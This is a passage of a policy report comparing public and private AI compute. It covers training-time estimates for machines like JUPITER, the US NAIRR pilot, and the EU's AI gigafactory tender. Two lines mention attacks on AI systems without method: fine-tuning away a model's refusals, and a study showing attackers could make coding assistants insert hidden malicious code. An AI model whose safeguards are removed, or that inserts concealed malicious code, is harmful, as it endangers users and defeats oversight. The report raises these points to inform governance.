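| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,000,000 | 824 | 91% |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,100,000 | 946 | 100% |

The chip counts for the three European machines come from the June 2026 edition of the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026). The ranking lists processor cores, so each count is the machine's core total divided by 204, the number of cores per chip. The counts cover only the chips that ran the ranking's benchmark, so the machines may hold slightly more. The TOP500 also gives the power that most machines drew during the test, but not for Isambard-AI, so its figure assumes the same power per chip as Alps, which uses the same hardware.

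The computing power figures for the private sites are Epoch AI's June projections for late June 2026 at New Carlisle, July at Colossus 2, October at Prometheus and November at Abilene. A later estimate supports the Colossus 2 figure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its *AI data centers* (2026) lists this as 7% of Colossus 2, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. The power figures are from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and Epoch expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They show how much power each site's computers could draw, not how much they use.

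Horizon, run by the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), is the newest American academic system. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reported in July that its 4,000 Blackwell chips were running, though most researchers were still waiting for access. TACC advertises 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10^19 operations a second, for AI work. That is twice what 4,000 Blackwell chips reach by the measure in the table, probably because TACC uses the higher peak that chip makers also quote, which assumes the chip can skip many zeros. UT Austin (2025) claims more AI computing power than any other university. Yet Horizon has only about 1% of the capacity of the largest private site, which is right at the cutoff Pilz and colleagues used for counting a system as an AI supercomputer.

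Supercomputer rankings make public machines look closer to the frontier than they are. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys and runs supercomputers with member states, points to JUPITER's fifth place in the November TOP500 in *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But the ranking uses high-precision arithmetic, which matters for physics and weather simulation and much less for AI. The machine in first place, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs only 3.6 times faster on a lower-precision test than on the ranking test, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) takes this as a sign that it has no AI accelerators. Entry is also voluntary, and most of the largest AI sites are missing.

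The five public machines in the table together have about 93,000 H100-equivalents. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million.

The US government plans to narrow the gap slightly. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, Equinox with 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. Solstice would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is 23% of the current Colossus 2 but only 7% of the 3.5 million that Epoch AI projects for a private site by November 2027. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, notes that it is unclear who will pay for Solstice or where it will be built, so it may not be a public machine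 in the ordinary sense. The EU's planned gigafactories are also meant to narrow the gap.

### What a whole public machine could train

A machine with 2% of the largest site's power can still train a large model if it runs for long enough. Splitting each chip's useful speed into its peak speed and the share of that peak it achieves gives:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak achieved × seconds

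JUPITER has about 24,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each. Chips never reach their peak in training, because they spend time waiting for data from one another and the run has to restart after failures. If they achieve 35% of it, JUPITER performs:

24,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 8.4 × 10^18 useful operations a second

At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold for extra scrutiny, takes about 14 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 138 days. Isambard-AI would need 66 days for the smaller run and 656 for the larger one. Colossus 2 could in theory finish the larger one in three days, if its owner could use every chip for one model.

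The inputs are reasonable, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. Colossus reached 2 × 10^20 operations a second with 200,000 chips, which confirms the peak speed of 10^15 per chip. Pilz and colleagues assume that training achieves 40% of peak rather than the 35% used here, which would shorten JUPITER's larger run to 121 days. Some developers now train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the peak and could halve the time. But few public teams have run 24,000 chips at once, and a team that reached only 20% of peak would need 241 days.

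Comparing whole sites exaggerates the gap in training, because no company uses its whole site for one run. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company machines between 2019 and 2025 had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed. Companies used the rest for experiments, other models and serving customers. If the same ratio holds in 2026, the largest run needs about 110,000 H100-equivalents, less than five times JUPITER's total. A 90-day run of that size at 40% of peak performance would use about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which JUPITER would take around 14 months to match.

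A fourteen-month training run is too long to be useful. Training compute for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and if that continued, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 even during a 138-day run. A government that gave all of JUPITER to one project could train a 10^25 FLOP model in a fortnight, but a 10^26 FLOP model would take 138 days and be well behind the frontier by the time it was finished. The government couldn't keep up with the leading companies year after year.

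### What one project can train

Public facilities almost never give one project the whole machine. They divide its time into accelerator-hours, each of which is one chip working for one hour, and share these among many users. Suppose a project wins 50,000 accelerator-hours, enough to use 64 chips for about a month:

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The project's grant provides about 160 times less compute than 10^25 FLOP and 1,600 times less than 10^26. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold every year, it would be more than four and a half years before a grant of the same size could produce what 10^25 FLOP produces now.

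A rule of thumb helps to show what such a grant is good for. Pre-training takes about six operations for every weight in the model and every token in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

With 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a project could train a respectable small model, with 3 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens. It would run on a good laptop. The table applies the same rule to grants of other sizes.

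| Accelerator-hours | What they amount to | Training compute (FLOP) | A model they could pre-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 chips for 26 days | 6.3 × 10^21 | 1 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens |
| 50,000 | 64 chips for a month | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3 billion weights on 3.5 trillion tokens |
| 1 million | 1,000 chips for six weeks | 1.3 × 10^24 | 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens |
| 100 million | 11,400 chips for a year | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.4 trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens |

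These are upper limits, because a real project also uses hours on tests and failed runs. The last row shows the time that the states behind the European Future AI Initiative may reserve for it each year. This is the only public arrangement described so far that could give a single institution more than 10^26 FLOP a year, although the laboratory would divide the time among several projects.

Ordinary public capacity is spread thinly. Schopf (2026), in *The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, says that TACC's machines serve about 3,000 projects and 40,000 users a year. If TACC shared all of Horizon's GPU time equally among 3,000 projects, each would get about 11,700 hours. On Horizon's Blackwell chips, that would allow nearly 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/270 of 10^25. TACC won't share the time equally, and many projects will want little or none of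 it, but much of it will also go to work unrelated to language models. The research teams that helped design Horizon simulate galaxies, earthquakes and viruses, and one team of physicists expects a single set of calculations to take six months.

The operator of a public machine can divide its hours among many small projects or a few large ones. Running nonstop, JUPITER provides about 210 million accelerator-hours a year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 8 million of them, as many as 160 grants of 50,000 hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 79 million, as many as nearly 1,600 grants. Officials would have to defend turning those researchers away so that one team could train a model already behind the private ones. Spreading the hours widely helps more people do research but produces no rival to the leading companies' models.

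The same limits on compute also limit the danger. A single grant-holder at a facility like JUPITER cannot secretly pre-train a model anywhere near the frontier, because it would take hundreds of times the usual grant and a noticeable part of the machine. Specialised biological models such as AlphaFold are an exception. For general-purpose models, the important decision is whether to give a project millions of hours. Such grants are rare, and officials can examine them before approval.

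### Running and adapting existing models

Most users of public machines don't need to pre-train a model. They can start from an open-weight one, which takes far less compute.

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token it generates, so a 500-token answer from a model with 70 billion weights takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. Chips achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when running models than when training them, because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. If they reach 10% of peak, a grant of 50,000 hours is enough for more than 250 million such answers.

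A public assistant would need more than one grant. Suppose 10 million people each asked it ten questions a day. Its operator would need about 800 chips if the questions arrived evenly around the clock, and perhaps three times as many at busy hours, or 2,400, which is a tenth of JUPITER. A reasoning model that generated ten times as many tokens per answer would need all of JUPITER at busy hours. These figures are rough, and a good engineering team could improve on them by answering many questions at once. But public machines seem big enough to run a useful service for a medium-sized country, as long as somebody else has trained the model and the other users can do without the machine.

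Fine-tuning takes even less compute. Training the same 70-billion-weight model on another 100 million tokens, roughly 75 million words, takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP by the rule of thumb. That is 33 accelerator-hours, or about two hours on 16 chips. A team ten times less efficient would still use less than 1% of a 50,000-hour grant. Distillation from a small set of examples can take less compute than fine-tuning.

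A hospital adapting a model to its own records and a misuser training away a model's refusals both need compute on this scale. A facility can keep its users far from the frontier by limiting the size of grants, but any limit that allowed useful research would also allow someone to fine-tune an existing dangerous model. The facility could prevent that only by reviewing what each project intends to do.

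## What the US National AI Research Resource has delivered

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has run as a pilot since January 2024, long enough to test some of the hopes and fears about public compute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, runs it as a federation with no supercomputer of its own. Federal agencies contribute time on machines they already fund, companies donate cloud credits and access to models, and researchers apply for a share.

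### From a research cloud to a pilot

In 2020 the two directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, called for a national research cloud. Congress took up the idea in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which required NSF and the White House science office to form a task force. According to NSF, the task force had twelve technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They included Li and Andrew Moore, then an executive at Google Cloud.

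The task force began work in June 2021 and in January 2023 delivered a plan that would cost $2.6 billion. Congress has never paid for it. In October 2023 President Biden instead signed an executive order that gave NSF and other agencies 90 days to launch a pilot, with a budget that relied on the agencies' existing resources, according to a presentation by the NAIRR Pilot (2024).

The pilot continued after President Trump rescinded the order that created it, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported NAIRR. But the pilot's priorities have shifted. At the launch, NSF said the pilot would initially support research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with uses in health care and the environment. The current list of goals starts with faster discovery and a larger AI workforce, and ends with interpretability, security and trust.

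Congress has not yet passed a law establishing NAIRR. Four senators from both parties first proposed one in July 2023 and did so again in April 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). The bill would give NSF a year to establish the resource permanently, under a management office that reports publicly every year. It would open NAIRR to researchers, teachers and students at American universities and non-profits, to federal employees who need it for their work, and to small businesses with federal funding. The office could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier. In September 2026 MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the pilot was continuing without permanent status.

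### How a researcher gets computing time

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) describes the application process. A researcher submits a proposal of under three pages with a calculation of the computing time the project needs. At least two reviewers read it in rounds held roughly once a month. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches approved projects to machines or credits, sometimes granting less than the researcher requested. Researchers get a decision within three months. Those approved wait another one to three weeks for an account and have a year to use the time. Projects must involve AI, and their results must be openly available.

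One of Dahan's examples is a course with 150 students, each of whom needs a large GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks:

150 students × 2 weeks × 10 hours = 3,000 GPU-hours

The NAIRR Pilot sets no upper limit on requests. If a machine is too full for an approved project, the project gets part of its request or moves to another machine, according to the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The review criteria include the team's experience, and Dahan advises applicants to show that they can work at the scale they propose. Considering experience makes sense when computing is scarce, but it favours groups that have had access before. NAIRR now offers start-up projects, which give a team time on one machine for up to three months after a review of at most two weeks. A newcomer can use a start-up project to gather the evidence needed for a larger request.

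### Who supplies what

NSF counted 14 federal agencies and 28 outside partners by 2026. Some supply only data or training. The table lists the larger contributions and a few that show how donors attach conditions.

| Provider | What it pledged | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| University supercomputing centres, mostly with NSF money | Time on shared GPU machines | Scientists outside NAIRR use them too |
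| Department of Energy | Time on the Summit supercomputer and on experimental AI hardware | Summit was near retirement |
| National Institutes of Health | Biomedical data and computing platforms | Some data needs special permission |
| Nvidia | $30 million of support, $24 million of it in cloud computing | Cloud offer on pause by September 2025 |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, and access to models | None stated |
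| Voltage Park, a cloud company | One million GPU-hours | None stated |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | On pause by September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in access to its models | Mostly for research on safety, evaluation and social effects |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers | For projects related to climate change |
| Vocareum, an education company | $2.4 million in teaching software and cloud resources | For 20,000 students |

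The companies set the dollar values of their own donations. FedTech (2024) described Nvidia's cloud offer as about 1,000 node-months, where a node is one server. Nvidia's servers of this type normally hold eight GPUs, so the offer comes to about 5.8 million GPU-hours, and Nvidia's $24 million valuation works out to about $4 per GPU-hour. The donation probably cost Nvidia much less than $24 million, since it makes the chips.

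### What the operations centre will and will not pay for

In September 2026 NSF took its largest step yet towards making NAIRR permanent. It awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The operations centre will coordinate the providers, build a single national portal, train and support users, and gradually take over functions from the pilot.

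The award does not buy computers, and the centre's listed tasks do not include paying for cloud time. Researchers will still depend on machines that agencies fund separately and on whatever companies donate. The award is $7 million a year, which would keep only about 200 GPUs running if the centre spent all of it on cloud time at $4 per GPU-hour. The full award is a little over 1% of the task force's $2.6 billion.

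New hardware is arriving through other budgets, and none of it will serve NAIRR alone. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, expects the NSF facility that houses Horizon to meet NAIRR users' need for large-scale computing. A smaller machine, Nexus, has $20 million from NSF and will also support NAIRR, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer*. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional hubs meant to widen access to computing.

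Spending on coordination is still defensible. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists the intensive work of connecting partners, resources and users among the lessons of the pilot's first year. Researchers also wanted a lot of training. A portal and a help desk can make existing machines more useful, but they cannot shorten the queue for a machine that is already full.

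### Demand, supply and who received time

The pilot has grown quickly. Its first round supported 35 projects, 27 on NSF machines and 8 on the Department of Energy's, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Antypas reported 350 approved projects by April 2025, and by September 2026 NSF counted over 800 projects and over 25 private partners. Bruch puts the number of research teams and educators, rather than projects, at about 900.

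By April 2025 researchers had made more than 600 requests, so a little over half had led to a project. That suggests demand exceeded supply, but it doesn't show by how much, because some of the other requests may have been weak or still under review, some approved projects received less than requested, and some researchers never applied.

The supply of computing power has been less steady. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that the pilot's first machines had the computing power of about 5,000 H100 chips. Summit supplied 87.5% of that and was due to close that October, which would leave the original machines with the equivalent of about 600. Dahan's list from January 2026 includes newer university machines with 1,360 chips of the H100's generation, plus older ones, but nothing from the Department of Energy on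 Summit's scale. Voltage Park's million chip-hours would keep those 1,360 chips busy for one month.

CSET also calculated that the computing time projects had received by mid-2024 came to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming every chip ran at its peak. That total, shared among all the projects, is less than a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

The recipients work in varied fields. David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a machine in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that showed how an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Other researchers trained a model to recognise farm pests from more than 134 million captioned images. A group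 at the University of California, San Diego is developing a model that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer. The projects come from all 50 states.

NSF has said less about what difference the computing made. Its two-year account mostly gives totals and promising projects, and a Nobel laureate's group might have found the computing time elsewhere. In its evaluation plan for the 2026 fiscal year, NSF proposed to study one priority topic, either the pilot's lessons for a full NAIRR or its early results, using interviews, documents and other methods. Neither topic covers what the researchers would have done without the pilot. NSF could learn more about that by comparing approved applicants with similar ones who narrowly missed out, and checking a few years later what each group had published and whose computers it had used.

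### Whether academics lack compute

The case for NAIRR assumes that a shortage of computing holds university researchers back. Two older studies give mixed evidence on this. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on large general-purpose models. Universities were relying more on models that companies had already trained. Besiroglu and colleagues feared that academics would become less able to scrutinise the industry.

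*The Main Resource Is the Human*, CSET's 2023 report on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, found that talent was a tighter constraint than computing. Many of the researchers would rather have hired another colleague than bought more chips.

These findings can both be true. A professor who gave up on training large models years ago may now do work that needs only four GPUs, and may truthfully tell a survey that four are enough. The survey would then miss the research nobody attempts. But the academic retreat from large models does not prove that a lack of computing power caused it, because companies also had more data and hired many of the people who knew how to train such models. The field has also changed a great deal since both studies.

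The pilot provides some later evidence, although its applicants already wanted resources. Antypas reports high demand from projects of many sizes and suggests that researchers may need to form consortia for the largest ones. She also lists access to trusted data as a central challenge. Responding to an early request for information, researchers complained about missing datasets, the work of cleaning data, and privacy rules. Even well-funded universities are short of chips. The American Institute of Physics quoted a Georgia Tech official as saying that growing demand for computing was hard to keep up with, although the university was spending around $200 million a year on AI-related research.

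So some researchers seem to be limited by computing, and others by skills or data. A professor with a good idea and no engineer may gain more from the new centre's training courses than from another thousand GPU-hours. A group that wants to train a large model from scratch still needs the chips.

### What NAIRR has changed about concentration

NAIRR has done more to widen access to AI research than to spread control over AI. Researchers on its projects can study models that companies have released, find their weaknesses and build specialised tools. They must also share what they produce, which helps people outside the universities that received computing time. For example, Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric uses a NAIRR machine to let researchers examine the internal workings of large models. This adds to the independent scrutiny that Besiroglu and colleagues feared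 would disappear.

NAIRR does not compete with the leading AI firms. It offers no assistant or model service to the public, and it provides far too little computing power to train a frontier model. Its users may help people understand the industry better, but their work does not force any company to lower its prices. NAIRR has given supporters a modest research programme, but not yet the public option that some of them wanted.

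### How far it depends on the donors

In the NAIRR pilot, much of the value has gone from companies to researchers, although AI Now and Data & Society expected NAIRR to subsidise the largest technology companies. Private contributions made up $80 million (73%) of the initial $110 million. Nvidia and Microsoft alone pledged $50 million.

The private share is smaller when measured by projects instead of dollars. Antypas reported that by the end of March 2025 agencies had supported 266 projects and industry 172, with some projects in both groups, so industry accounted for 39% of the combined count. The dollar figure probably exaggerates the private share because donors set their own prices and the pilot relied on existing public machines. However, the largest computing awards came from work with industry and the Department of Energy, so companies mattered most to the projects with the biggest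 needs.

Donated computing can also become unavailable. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "On Pause" in September 2025, and Dahan's list still had them paused in January 2026. This does not show that any company withdrew support, since researchers may have used up the donations. Either way, the effect was the same for applicants who needed those clouds. Computing from Microsoft, Voltage Park, and IBM with its partners was still available.

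Donors also have some influence over which research happens. Anthropic's gift went to climate projects and OpenAI's mostly to safety and social effects. These are worthwhile subjects, but the companies chose them. Company representatives also sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can hide their proposals from the private partners, which protects researchers who plan to criticise one of them, but researchers who need a company's cloud don't have this option.

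The public machines reduce dependence on cloud companies but not on Nvidia, which made almost all the GPUs on Dahan's list. The exceptions include a San Diego machine with 336 Intel accelerators and experimental systems from smaller firms such as Cerebras and Groq. These let researchers try alternatives, though Nvidia hardware still provides most of the capacity.

Future funding could make NAIRR more dependent on donations. A House version of the CREATE AI Act would rely on donations from agencies and industry instead of new federal money, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. The Senate bill does not authorise a specific sum. Fees might help, but the users NAIRR is most meant to reach are the least able to pay them.

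NAIRR's public funding is uncertain too. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026 after the White House had asked for $3.9 billion, and the White House has requested about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. AAU, an association of research universities, says the request would also cut NSF programmes that support AI. If Congress approved the request this time, NSF would have less money for its own machines, and NAIRR would depend more on its company partners.

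## The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union has put far more money into computers for AI than agencies and donors have pledged to NAIRR. The European Commission's main concern is Europe's dependence on foreign companies, whereas NAIRR's supporters worry about researchers who cannot afford machines. In September 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called a European AI "essential for our future independence" (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technological sovereignty, called access to gigafactory-scale computing "a strategic necessity for Europe" (ITPro, *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*).

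### Sovereignty and competition

The sovereignty argument overlaps with the case against a few dominant firms, because the firms that dominate cloud computing in Europe are American. But a policy can satisfy one argument and fail the other. Suppose a single European company took over all the cloud business that Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have in Europe. A French hospital could then keep its records with a supplier that answers only to European courts, and a decision in Washington could not cut it off, but it would have one supplier to choose from instead of three. If ten American companies competed for its business instead, the hospital would have more choice, but a decision in Washington could still cut it off.

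EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rules for consortia that want to build a gigafactory, define sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep autonomous control of the site. This definition does not depend on the number of suppliers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) makes the computing time that the EU buys free for public bodies and for the innovation work of small and growing companies. That could help start-ups compete, but mostly against firms that build AI products rather than cloud companies.

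### From AI factories to gigafactories

The programme began with the AI factories, where start-ups and small firms get free support as well as time on public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU counts 19 factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, and 13 linked "antennas". The Council judged that even the most advanced factories could develop mainly mid-range models, and that the next generation of frontier models would need sites with at least three to four times as many chips.

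In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, an investment scheme that included a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories. An informal call for expressions of interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro, with possible locations in ten countries. Orru reported in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026* that OpenAI was among the companies that expressed interest.

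The Commission first planned the formal call for December 2025 and then for early 2026, but EuroHPC JU had no legal power to support gigafactories until Regulation 2026/150 changed the law in January 2026. The call opened on 30 July under a revised plan for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of EU and national money. *Sliby vs. realita*, from the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, describes this as half of what the Commission first meant to invest. If so, the average per site has fallen from €4 billion to about €1.4 billion. Bidders can also seek support from InvestAI and the European Investment Bank, so the €10 billion may not be the only public finance.

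The Commission expects companies to add at least €20 billion and wants industry to lead. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) describes the public authorities as an "anchor customer", a large early customer whose orders help a builder raise money. Unlike the AI factories, whose machines are owned by a public body, the gigafactories will be owned by a private or mixed consortium.

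### How much of the money is certain

EuroHPC JU divides the call into two lots by size. Each consortium builds a smaller site in the first phase and expands it in the second. The chip counts in the table are H100-equivalents.

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
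| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| EU money, phase 2 | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each | Up to €4 billion |

Participating states must at least match every euro from the EU, which is how €5 billion becomes €10 billion.

Only the phase 1 funding is legally committed. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, and the current one ends in 2027. The €4 billion for phase 2 depends on governments and the European Parliament agreeing the 2028–2034 budget, on a successor to EuroHPC JU, and on later decisions to release the money. Including matching funds, about €2 billion of the €10 billion is formally committed, though some national parliaments have not yet approved their countries' shares.

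The sites would be large by the standards of public computing. A finished Lot 2 site must have at least about four times the computing power of JUPITER, Europe's strongest AI factory, but that minimum is about 9% of the computing power of Colossus 2, a private site. If all seven finished sites were built to their minimums, together they would have a little over half the computing power of Colossus 2. Consortia score points for exceeding the minimum, but they get no EU money beyond the ceiling for their lot.

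### What the public would buy

The regulation let the EU either pay for part of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or promise in advance to buy computing time of the same value. EuroHPC JU chose to buy time, so the consortium has to raise all the money to build the site. Public payments start only when the site opens and then run for five years.

The EU's share has two limits, and the lower one applies:

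EU payment = the smaller of (fixed sum for the lot) and (17% of the cost of the computing equipment)

The equipment includes chips, storage, networking, racks, their cooling and the essential software. Land, buildings, electricity and staff do not count.

Take a Lot 2 site that opens with 40,000 chips. Colossus's hardware cost about $35,000 per chip, so suppose this site's costs €30,000 per chip, or €1.2 billion altogether. Then 17% is €204 million. The fixed sum for phase 1 is €200 million, which is slightly lower, so the EU pays that. The states match it, and the public side spends €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. If it pays €2.50 for an hour on one chip, it can buy:

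€80 million ÷ €2.50 = 32 million chip-hours a year

The site supplies 40,000 × 8,760, or about 350 million, chip-hours a year. So the public gets about 9% of the site's capacity, equivalent to 3,650 chips. At €1.50 per chip-hour, it would get 15%.

If all seven sites opened on these terms, the public side would spend €400 million a year and receive 160 million chip-hours at the higher price or 267 million at the lower one. JUPITER can supply about 210 million a year, so Phase 1 would give the public roughly the capacity of one more JUPITER, though JUPITER also serves scientists who don't work on AI. The rest of the new capacity would belong to the consortia, which could sell it as they liked within the rules.

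Public bodies would receive more than raw machine time. In Lot 2, 60% of the first contract pays for platforms on which developers train and adapt models, and 40% pays for finished services such as hosted models and translation. In Lot 1 the split is even. Finished services suit a town council that wants to use AI but has no engineers, though they leave less machine time for training. In the example, 60% of 32 million hours is about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough for two training runs at the AI Act's threshold but far too little to train a frontier model. If a public project needs a very large block of chips at once, the operator only has to make its best effort to provide one.

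The same arithmetic makes the €10 billion total doubtful. Suppose the example site expands to the minimum of 100,000 chips at the same price. Its equipment would cost €3 billion in total, and 17% of that is €510 million, about half the €1 billion ceiling. The site would need €5.9 billion of equipment to collect the full amount, but EuroHPC JU estimates that an entire gigafactory will cost €4–5 billion or more. If all seven sites stopped at the minimum size, the EU would pay about €3.1 billion instead of €5 billion. Cheaper chips would lower the figure further. EuroHPC JU nevertheless tells bidders to assume the full phase 2 sums in their financial plans.

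### Why the operators need other customers

The public purchase helps a consortium to borrow, but it covers only part of the site's costs. Suppose the example site's equipment costs €240 million a year over a five-year life, and buildings, electricity, staff and interest cost another €100 million a year. The public would pay €80 million of the €340 million annual total, and other customers would have to pay the remaining €260 million. To qualify as a bidder, a consortium needs to have earned only €5 million from selling this kind of service over the past three years.

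A hyperscaler could fill that gap with one contract. Under the tender, a gigafactory may rent capacity to global companies as anchor customers. Those customers may run their part of the site themselves, and the services they sell from it "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Microsoft, for example, could rent a large part of a site and sell computing from it to European companies under its own brand. The operator would still have to screen the users of that capacity.

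Open Future thinks this undermines the programme's purpose, because the companies with enough demand to make such sites profitable will probably include those whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. It cites the Commission's own assessment of the European data centre market, which found that builders often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. EuroHPC JU does require bidders to plan for a wider European customer base over time, and evaluators will score the plan. But Open Future also questions whether Europe will ever have enough demand for very large sites. If European companies turn out to need small models and modest machines instead, the EU will have invested in the wrong infrastructure and pushed its AI industry towards it.

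Open Future wrote before anyone had submitted a bid, and at least one bidder has found European customers. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that already builds data centres, has signed agreements with the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and the German firm Polarise. Lupa.cz reports that the two want to take tens of megawatts between them. EuroHPC JU's guide figure for the first phase of a Lot 1 site is 15 to 30 megawatts, so two customers like these could fill most of that phase. The agreements are still statements of intent. Multiverse is also a member of the Spanish consortium, so evaluators adding up demand across bids will have to avoid counting the same customer twice.

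AI industry associations wanted a stricter rule from the start. In a March 2026 letter, EAIF (2026) argued that opening publicly funded capacity to the hyperscalers whose dominance the initiative was meant to counter would be inconsistent. It asked the EU to reserve capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, small firms and research institutions, and to admit others only with prior approval and where that served European interests.

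The regulation already reserves the EU's purchased hours for users in member states and associated countries. EAIF's demand would affect the other 90% or so, which public money only helps to finance and for which the final rules require approval only when an agreement with a foreign entity might raise concerns about the EU's interests or security. Reserving those hours too would protect sovereignty better, but operators like the one in the example would have to find €260 million a year in Europe, and fewer companies would bid.

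### How much control Europe would have

The tender sets strong conditions on legal control and daily operation. A company controlled by EU nationals or entities must lead each consortium. The host must be established in a member state, and its staff or the lead company's staff must run the critical systems from inside the EU. Data about the site's operation must also stay in the EU. A public body with members from the Commission and the funding states can veto a change of ownership or a move of critical equipment out of the EU. These conditions are valuable to hospitals and ministries because a foreign court could not simply order the operator to hand over their files.

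The conditions on technology are much weaker. Bidders should have a European software system running within four years of opening, using open source where possible. EuroHPC JU only encourages them to consider European chip designs by phase 2. Companies from more than 60 countries and territories, including the United States but not China, may join a consortium. The Commission's letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm followed a trade deal between the EU and the United States, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

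The scoring has a similar balance. EuroHPC JU gives up to 60 of the 100 "impact" points for contributions to strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty, but impact is only a fifth of the quality score, so that criterion is worth 12%, compared with 40% for the financial plan. Some technical criteria also cover sovereignty, and a bid that scores too low on strategic autonomy fails. Still, a bidder with a sound business plan and a cautious approach to replacing American technology could do well.

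Virkkunen explained the Commission's choice of American chips in December 2025, telling reporters that the EU unfortunately could not yet design and make such chips and would have to buy them abroad. She would admit foreign companies to the consortia if European ones held the majority and no "high-risk" supplier took part. The Commission also hopes that large, predictable orders will encourage European chip designers, but buying Nvidia's chips will help those designers only if they win some later orders. The regulation lets EuroHPC JU negotiate framework contracts for scarce parts such as advanced chips, and one buyer for seven sites might get better terms than seven separate buyers.

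Depending on foreign chips is also less immediately risky than depending on a foreign cloud. A European customer cut off by an American cloud company would lose the service that day, whereas chips already in a European data centre would normally keep working for years after a US export ban. The EU would have time to look for alternatives, unless chips came to need regular permission from their makers to keep running, as Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested. The gigafactories could therefore make Europe safer from a sudden cut-off even if all their chips were American. But they would do little to loosen Nvidia's hold on the market, which the competition argument would require.

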